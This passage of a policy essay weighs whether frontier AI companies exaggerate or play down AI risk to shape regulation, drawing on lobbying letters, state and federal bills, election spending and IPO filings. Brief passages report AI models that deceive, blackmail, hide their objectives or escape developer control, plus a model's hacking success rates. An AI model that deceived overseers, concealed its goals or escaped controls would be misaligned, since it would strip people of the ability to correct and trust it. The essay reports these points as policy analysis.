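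Altman, whose company OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview for *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". Dresser competes with Anthropic for business customers, and she was complaining about how it sells itself to them.

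A company that frightens people to attract customers would do so even if no legislature existed. The launch did have features that could help sales. Anthropic let some of the world's richest companies try a product that it considered too dangerous for the general public. It provided up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its next Mythos-class model, at twice the price of its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

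The warning was also largely accurate. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model. The simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

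Altman and the institute may both be right, because an advertisement can be true. Anthropic could have believed what it said and still chosen the most dramatic presentation to impress customers. The quick public release doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer such models widely once it had good enough safeguards, and Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Critics can reply that the danger was perhaps not so grave if two months of work made the model safe enough to sell. Three days after the release, the government issued the order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, so if Anthropic was using fear as marketing, it alarmed the government too much.

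Platformer's column argues that Mythos showed chief executives were honest when they warned about new risks. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Mythos does show that a warning about hacking was well founded. But hacking is misuse, and the inflation account is about extinction. We can't infer what anyone believes about extinction from either the model or the institute's tests.

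Danger helps sell a product only when it is a sign of ability. A bank might pay more for a model that can find flaws no human has noticed, but it won't pay more for one that ignores instructions. A company that cared only about sales would therefore talk freely about misuse and as little as possible about misalignment. Critics would probably call this pattern corrosive capture, even though the company was only trying not to put off customers. Anthropic's published research on models that deceive and blackmail doesn't fit the pattern, which suggests that marketing explains at most part of what Anthropic says.

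### What a warning tells a rival

By making the announcement, Anthropic also told every competitor that it had built something they might not have. Ding (2026) models the consequences in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

There are two laboratories, A and B. A tests its model and learns privately how advanced its research is and whether the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, A can publish proof of the danger or keep quiet, but it cannot fake a warning. Only A knows the cost of publishing, which includes having the evidence checked and removing details that would help attackers. Once A has published, outside defenders can start fixing the problem. B sees only whether A has issued a warning, then decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or bring forward its next research investment.

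A warning gives B reasons both to hold back and to hurry. It proves the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier for B as well. But dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that A is ahead, while B still has time to catch up.

The outcome depends on six numbers. The values here are invented, and *b* now stands for a benefit, not a belief:

- *q* = 0.6 is the chance that A is advanced, given that it has found a danger.
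- *u* = 0.4 is how likely B must think it, after a warning, that A is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile. It reflects what B would gain by catching up and the cost and risk of rushing.
- *K*_H = 3 is what A loses if it is advanced and B speeds up.
- *K*_L = 1 is what A loses if it is less advanced and B speeds up.
- *b* = 2 is what A gains from issuing a warning, before costs. This includes its own benefit from making an accident less likely, as well as any outside reward.
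- *C* = 10 is the highest possible cost of publishing. The actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *C*.

*K*_H is larger than *K*_L because an advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to lose.

Suppose first that B never reacted to warnings. A would then publish whenever the cost was below 2, which is 20% of the time, whether or not it was advanced. B would conclude from a warning that A had a 60% chance of being advanced. That is above its threshold of 40%, so it would want to speed up after all. Now suppose that B always sped up. An advanced A would lose 3 in order to gain 2, so it would never warn. Every warning would come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to hurry. So B must speed up after some warnings and not others. The probability *x* that it does so is

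*x* = *b* / [*K*_H + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*)] = 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.43.

This formula applies when *q* is greater than *u* and the result is at most 1. A then publishes whenever the cost is less than b minus its expected loss from B speeding up. An advanced laboratory therefore reports (2 − 3 × 0.43) / 10, or about 7%, of the dangers it finds. A less advanced one reports (2 − 1 × 0.43) / 10, or about 16%. At these rates exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

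The advanced laboratory has the same evidence and faces the same range of costs, but it keeps quiet more often because it has more to lose from rivals trying to catch up. The model has no government, laws or voters, so this silence has nothing to do with avoiding regulation. An outsider who discovered that the leading laboratory was publishing 7% of the dangers it knew about would probably accuse it, wrongly in this case, of hiding them from regulators.

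Ding's formulas also show how the result changes if warnings earn a bigger reward or if A can warn defenders without B finding out.

| How A can warn | B speeds up after a public warning | Dangers reported by an advanced A | Dangers reported by a less advanced A |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public only, *b* = 2 | 43% | 7% | 16% |
| In public only, *b* = 3 | 65% | 10% | 23% |
| In confidence only, *b* = 2 | No public warnings | 20% | 20% |
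| In public (*b* = 2) or in confidence (benefit of 1.7) | 10% | 17% | 19% |

A bigger outside reward for warning produces more warnings, but the rival, B, also reacts to them more often. Ding counts publicity as an outside reward, so this bears on the charge that warnings are marketing. If a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings make an accident less likely overall, even though they sometimes spur a rival on, because it would otherwise have no reason to accept the drawbacks of warning. A laboratory that also gets good publicity might issue a warning that speeds up the race more than it protects anyone.

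The confidential option works better, and it makes public silence harder to interpret. In the last row of the table, about half of an advanced laboratory's warnings are confidential. These reach the people who need to fix the problem, but a critic who counted only public statements would miss them.

The model is theoretical, and there is limited real-world evidence that warnings prompt rivals to speed up. OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security experts access to its models soon after the Mythos announcement, but the programme had been running since February. Ding says the public record cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark scores for Mythos, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning. A better example of a company reacting to a rival's progress is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem,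 a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reports that it began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Ding's model also explains silence about some dangers better than others. B speeds up only if *q* is greater than *u*, so the danger must be good evidence of a lead worth chasing. The discovery that a model can break into any major operating system probably meets that condition. An agent that ignores its instructions may not, because a mediocre model can do that too. If it doesn't, rivals have no reason to react, and fear of them cannot explain a company's silence. Ding's model is therefore a weaker alternative to the downplaying account, which concerns misalignment, except where the misbehaviour also reveals an impressive new ability, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

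## What the companies have asked lawmakers for

Outsiders can't observe executives' motives directly, but many of the letters their companies send to legislators are public. In them, companies ask for changes to particular clauses, which are easier to judge than warnings about the future. It helps to know whether a rule would bind the company that wants it, whether it would burden rivals more, and whether it was stricter or weaker than the alternative then under consideration. Almost every frontier AI company says it supports regulation, which can be true even of a company that backs the weakest bill proposed.

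The table gives five companies' positions on the main laws and proposals of 2024 and 2025. A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk backed it |
| Federal override of state laws | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year version | Asked for it | Lobbied for it | — |
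| SB 53, California | Wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | — |
| RAISE Act, New York | Welcomed the signed law | Criticised an early text, welcomed the signed law | — | Opposed through an industry alliance | — |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed, with objections | Refused | Signed one chapter |

### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

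In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He had obtained European Commission records showing that in September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a white paper objecting to proposals that might have put general-purpose models in the act's high-risk class. That class carries strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and set lighter requirements for their makers.

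OpenAI asked lawmakers to weaken the high-risk rules, which would have applied to it. If the change affected competition at all, it would have shifted work onto businesses that build products with OpenAI's models, which are more its customers than its rivals. OpenAI's own influence is doubtful, since Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments and had far more lobbyists.

The white paper doesn't contradict Altman's testimony either, because he asked the Senate to license models much more capable than GPT-3. These positions suited OpenAI, because the restrictions would fall on models that nobody had built yet rather than the ones it was selling. But someone who honestly thought that only future models might be harmful would have taken the same positions.

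The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Shortly before that, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

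Signing imposed little extra burden on the companies, because the act bound them anyway and the code made compliance simpler. xAI's partial signature is more informative than the full ones, because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected those on transparency and copyright. This suggests that safety rules were not its main objection to European law.

### SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote to oppose SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. That August, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told Scott Wiener, its author, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. He thought Congress should deal with AI's risks to national security. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule.

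Musk supported the bill, although xAI would have had to comply with it. He had been calling for AI regulation for years, and xAI had no lead to protect because it was well behind the leading AI companies at the time.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalise a developer after a catastrophe if the developer's precautions had been unreasonable, rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. It also wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Legislators accepted much of this. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this.

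Amodei gave his account of these events in a post on 7 December 2026. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, he thought Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and all of them hated it far more than most legislation. So he drafted several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsor. He then developed one of them with Anthropic's lawyers and wrote most of the letter proposing the amendments. He also phoned the governor.

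Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so nobody can tell whether a company's neutrality could ever have been enough. Amodei's explanation fits the order of events, since Anthropic first asked for a milder bill and then gave that bill more help than any of its large competitors except Musk. The amendments eased the duties of every developer the bill covered, so they gave Anthropic no particular advantage over its rivals. The amended bill was weaker than Wiener's original text, but it would still have regulated developers more strictly than no bill at all.

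Still, a company that would have to obey the law had written part of it. Alexey Fateev, one of the many people who attacked Amodei's post online, asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American laws. Others suspected that Amodei wanted strict rules in order to suppress open models. Fateev has some reason for concern whatever the draft contains, because a legislator who accepts a company's wording may not notice what the company has left out. The suspicion about open models fits these amendments much less well, since open developers can more easily comply with a bill that imposes fewer duties before release.

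### Overriding the states

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan, and several companies asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI proposed giving developers relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that a16z wanted a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development" and that Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models. Amazon complained about a growing patchwork of rules but did not ask Congress to override them. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

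TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, went further and asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier development until national standards existed. A company's silence on a question in its own submission is therefore weaker evidence of its position than it looks, because its trade group may ask for something on its behalf. TechNet's request doesn't show that Anthropic agreed, though, since trade groups rarely need every member's consent.

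In its 2024 letter about SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules instead of California. But the federal scheme it asked for in 2025 was voluntary, so developers would have had fewer binding duties than under either a state law or an ordinary federal one.

That spring, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill, with no federal safety standard attached. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he said that ten years was far too long given how quickly the technology was changing, and that the ban could leave regulators without any active oversight. He wanted a national rule requiring developers of the most capable models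 to publish how they test them, reduce risks and decide on release.

A rule like that would have bound Anthropic but required it to change very little, because it already published most of this information. A more secretive developer would have had to change somewhat more. The rule was also much stricter than the moratorium, under which no legislature at any level would have been making safety rules.

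The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and in November House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025). LawAI, a legal research group, correctly predicted that this would probably fail. It also pointed out that an ordinary bill would need votes from several Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans would have to offer them something in exchange. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

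The companies that wanted a moratorium had money, access and a sympathetic president, but they lost in an almost unanimous vote. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this was at most an attempt at corrosive capture, because policy didn't change.

By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the kind of bargain LawAI described. It combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should reject it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. In July the two representatives introduced a successor,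 the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency law. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the change in July 2025 and described the experts' approach as "trust, but verify".

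The following month, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had committed itself to the code in July and already had a federal agreement, so its proposal would have added almost nothing to its duties. The proposal would have burdened some competitors slightly more. Meta, for example, had just refused to sign the code, and would have needed either a federal agreement or separate Californian paperwork. The effect on Meta was probably incidental, because OpenAI mainly argued against making companies follow several overlapping sets of rules. But its proposal was weaker than the one before the legislature, since California would have depended on other governments to enforce largely voluntary commitments.

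Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that, without a legal duty, growing competition could push developers to disclose less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race predicts this kind of request, for a law that bound Anthropic itself and, as a disclosure rule, did little to hurt its rivals.

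Anthropic was less enthusiastic about the first version of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark worried that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical breaches, which he saw as a real risk to smaller companies. A firm trying to use the law against start-ups would have kept quiet about that risk. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both then welcomed it and called for federal legislation. OpenAI had tried to soften much the same duties in California, but California had since imposed them, so a similar law in New York added very little to its obligations.

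Amodei wrote in December 2026 that after SB 53 Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing Illinois' law, which he considers the strongest in the country. If his account of his own company's work is accurate, Anthropic was asking several legislatures for stricter rules than it already faced, and in most of those states the alternative was no rule.

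Such bills also have opponents outside the companies. A frontier AI bill by the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia failed in the state senate in 2026 after the Trump administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Counting every failed safety bill as a success for industry lobbyists would be a mistake in this case, unless there is evidence that companies were behind the letter.

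### Money in elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, mostly from a16z and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name. By the end of the year it had raised about $125 million. The group wants a single, light national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. Other legislators considering a safety bill would have noticed that choice whether or not he won.

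In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei later described the donation as paying for a counterweight to Leading the Future. Meta committed $65 million to its own groups, which concentrate on state elections.

| Group or company | Amount | Broad aim |
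|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $125 million raised by the end of 2025 | A light national framework instead of state laws |
| Meta's own groups | $65 million committed by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

On these figures, Leading the Future had raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave, so most of the industry's known political money was on the side of fewer rules. This is hard to reconcile with the broadest form of the inflation account, which says that the industry as a whole is paying for heavy regulation.

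It is less clear what Anthropic's gift shows about its motives. The gift helped candidates who wanted rules that would bind Anthropic, but $20 million wasn't much of a sacrifice for a company whose revenue was growing so fast, and critics can say it was a cheap way to buy influence over those rules. The same is true of the donors on the other side, who could easily afford what they gave.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to help AI legislation, because Republicans had largely followed Trump in dismissing such legislation. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, though the White House may resist. In Utah, Fiefia defeated a sitting senator and will join the chamber where his bill died.

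Midterms usually go against the president's party, and AI was one issue among many, so these results shouldn't be credited to either side's money. But spending on this scale didn't secure a Congress hostile to regulation.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic told reporters that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", its published policy programme. Within hours AI safety advocates, who had often treated Anthropic as an ally, were attacking it.

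Their main complaint was about how hard the draft would make it to stop a dangerous model. The conditions come from Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model's release or use only if

- the risk was both foreseeable and imminent;
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
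- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department could stop the company only by petitioning a federal court and making the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

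Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. His objection is fair, but it slightly overstates the imbalance, since a court would weigh harms only after the government had shown an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Showing that risk in time is the more serious difficulty. To block OpenAI's model under Anthropic's draft after the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, the government would have had to prove what the model was about to do.

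Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine the developers' models and safety practices, and would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could choose and pay its evaluator, provided that the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that gave a harsh verdict might not be hired again. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way, but those auditors need a licence and follow standards set by others. The evaluators would only have to register and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

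The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

The FRONTIER Act as it stood in October would have overridden most of the same state laws, so the two proposals differed mainly in what they offered in return. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and make a dangerous model easier to block. Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thought it probably made a court order harder to get than under existing law. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. As Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI argued, if Congress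 is going to override the states, it should at least create rules that can change over time. Hashim, however, thinks the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' own security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

The draft would have bound Anthropic, and nothing in these provisions would have burdened its rivals more than Anthropic itself. Inexpensive, self-certified evaluations would do little to keep competitors out of the market. In October, the draft was also the weaker of the two main proposals on the points that safety advocates cared about most. Hashim suspects that Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already punished it. He cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears rules aimed at itself more than it fears that the government will be unable to regulate anybody.

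That is a believable motive after the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June order over Claude Fable 5. Even a company sincerely alarmed about AI might then reasonably want a judge between itself and the executive branch, but it would still be asking for a weaker safety law partly to protect itself.

### Anthropic's defence

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a long response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, and answers it point by point. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices that wanted to see its ideas written as legislation, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He added that some of Amodei's proposals had only just appeared, and Anthropic was still working out whether they could go into a bill.

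Cimino said Anthropic had believed since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise that part of the draft, in particular to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

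Cimino defended the court's role in blocking models by comparing it with existing law on workplace safety and chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and somebody could abuse it, but the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never uses it. Mowshowitz noted that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants AI law to work the same way, with the model taken down before the dispute is argued, because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo.

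The comparison therefore helps the critics more than it helps Anthropic, unless the final text has an equally fast procedure. Mowshowitz's own preference has a drawback, though. He describes the June order against Anthropic's models as ad hoc and damaging, and he thinks a formal power with a quick appeal would be better.

Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's national-security powers or export controls. If so, it would not have prevented a repeat of the June order, which rested on those powers. This weakens the theory that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from the Trump administration, or at least suggests that the protection was incomplete. Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by saying they came directly from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

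Amodei addressed this in his 7 December post, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation and people should now judge the company by what it did. Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's framework in legislative language, and the result was not a complete bill or even a first draft of one. His team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a full bill, and making the override of state laws too broad.

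He also said he had never read it. He explained that for a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress.

This makes it unlikely that Amodei personally chose the clauses that critics disliked, but it does less to excuse the company. Anthropic's staff wrote those clauses and gave them to people who write laws, and in October Anthropic itself called the document a "bill". A legislator's assistant who received it would have taken it as a statement of what Anthropic was prepared to accept, which was Mowshowitz's main objection. Outsiders could examine the draft clause by clause and compare it with the FRONTIER Act only because somebody leaked it. Most of the requests that OpenAI, Google or Meta made in private meetings have not become public, so it is hard to know how often other companies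 hand over similar documents.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Public opinion on AI has changed a lot since the summer, and so have the bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

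| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Introduced in July, since revised | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Newly introduced | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harms, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

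None of these bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass by early January in the new Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months. The executive branch is moving faster. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

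The three bills are so new in their present form that the companies' earlier requests are the best guide to their positions. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI, Google, a16z and TechNet asked for that in 2025 and Anthropic's draft included it two months ago. The MONITOR Act resembles the licensing system that Altman proposed in 2023, so OpenAI's response to it would be a good test of whether he still wants one.

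Anthropic's latest public requests come closest to the SAFE AI Act. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own successors without human help), and controls on the pace of frontier development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily and already works with embedded evaluators. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

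This programme is much stricter than the draft that leaked six weeks earlier. It also includes a request for the common limit on speed that the White House accord left out.

Such a limit might also help Anthropic against its rivals, depending on how Congress wrote it. A temporary cap on how capable any model could be would make the leading company wait while the others caught up, whereas a cap on how fast each company could improve would let the leader keep its lead.

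## What the companies have said to different audiences and over time

Frontier AI companies describe the dangers of their technology to legislators, regulators, investors and newspaper readers. If a company misrepresents those dangers to influence regulation, its account of them should vary with the audience or the political climate.

### News reports and comments to regulators

The AI Accountability Lab's study of 100 news articles found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture. It also recorded the arguments people used to justify them. Forty-nine articles contained at least one such argument, and the researchers grouped the arguments into eleven recurring narratives. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest, such as winning the AI race. The table gives the share of articles for four of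 the five most common narratives.

| Narrative | All 100 articles | 25 hand-picked articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

None of the eleven arguments is about extinction risk. It had a fair chance to appear, because one of the three periods the researchers searched was around the first global AI summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023 and devoted largely to catastrophic risks. But the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse capture, so they would have counted a company's call for licensing to prevent extinction only if they considered the call itself an instance of capture.

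The list doesn't include a claim that AI systems are safely under control either, so it doesn't directly support the downplaying account. It fits the broader charge of corrosive capture better, since nearly all the common arguments are reasons to have fewer rules regardless of how dangerous AI is.

The percentages are rough. Researchers had shared the hand-picked articles in a private forum because they were about capture, which probably explains why the narratives are so much more common in those articles. The Reuters articles stop in March 2025, more than a year before the break-ins of 2026. News reports are also an imperfect measure of what companies say, because journalists choose what to print and officials make some of the same arguments. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same capture tactics for 21 articles, agreed on at least one tactic for another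 44 and on none for the remaining 35, then resolved their differences through discussion. The study gives no agreement figures for the narratives.

Companies also write to regulators directly. American federal agencies invite public comments when they plan a rule or want information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. They wanted to know whether businesses practise "information capture", meaning gaining control over a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match.

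They found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of the businesses' comments cited their own organisation's work, which was no more than one would expect from the other groups. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their trade associations.

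Tran and colleagues counted citations and did not measure what anybody said about risk. The businesses in their study come from every industry, and frontier developers are a small part of the total. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes companies' own technical reports, so a developer could have pointed a regulator to its safety tests without citing any research articles. The study's results make it less likely that companies are using public comments to overwhelm regulators with evidence of either danger or safety, but companies have other ways to reach officials, including private meetings and testimony.

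### What investors hear

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market debut on 26 October 2026. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main things that could go wrong. Anthropic's description is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The gravest warning in Anthropic's SEC filing is about extinction. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the filing says "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers don't build and run it with proper safeguards. Anthropic is more specific about misalignment. Its models write a large share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Nolan's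 *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that if the models misbehaved in that work, the result could be models "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become worse at measuring how well aligned they are.

Anthropic also tells investors that its position on safety could cost them money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a warning about "disproportionate regulatory action". The inflation account holds only if a company expects to gain more from protective rules than it loses by raising the alarm, and by October 2026 Anthropic had put the possible loss in writing. But the Pentagon had just blacklisted the company, so the filing is little evidence of what it expected in earlier years.

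SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, is a useful comparison because it sought investors in the same year. The risk factors in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, begin with 18 pages on the whole business, including its AI products.

| Subject | Anthropic | SpaceX, first 18 pages of risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | No warning |
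| Loss of control | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | No warning, though "AI deception" appears in a list of legal and content problems |
| Politics and regulation | "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" | New laws could "delay or halt deployment of new systems" |

In those pages SpaceX is most specific about its chatbot Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. SpaceX discloses investigations into whether people used its AI products to make sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Regulators were already pursuing these problems, which could soon cost the company money.

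The 18 pages on business risks in SpaceX's prospectus don't mention extinction. But Elon Musk, the chief executive, who also controls the company, put the chance of annihilation by AI at 20% on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025.

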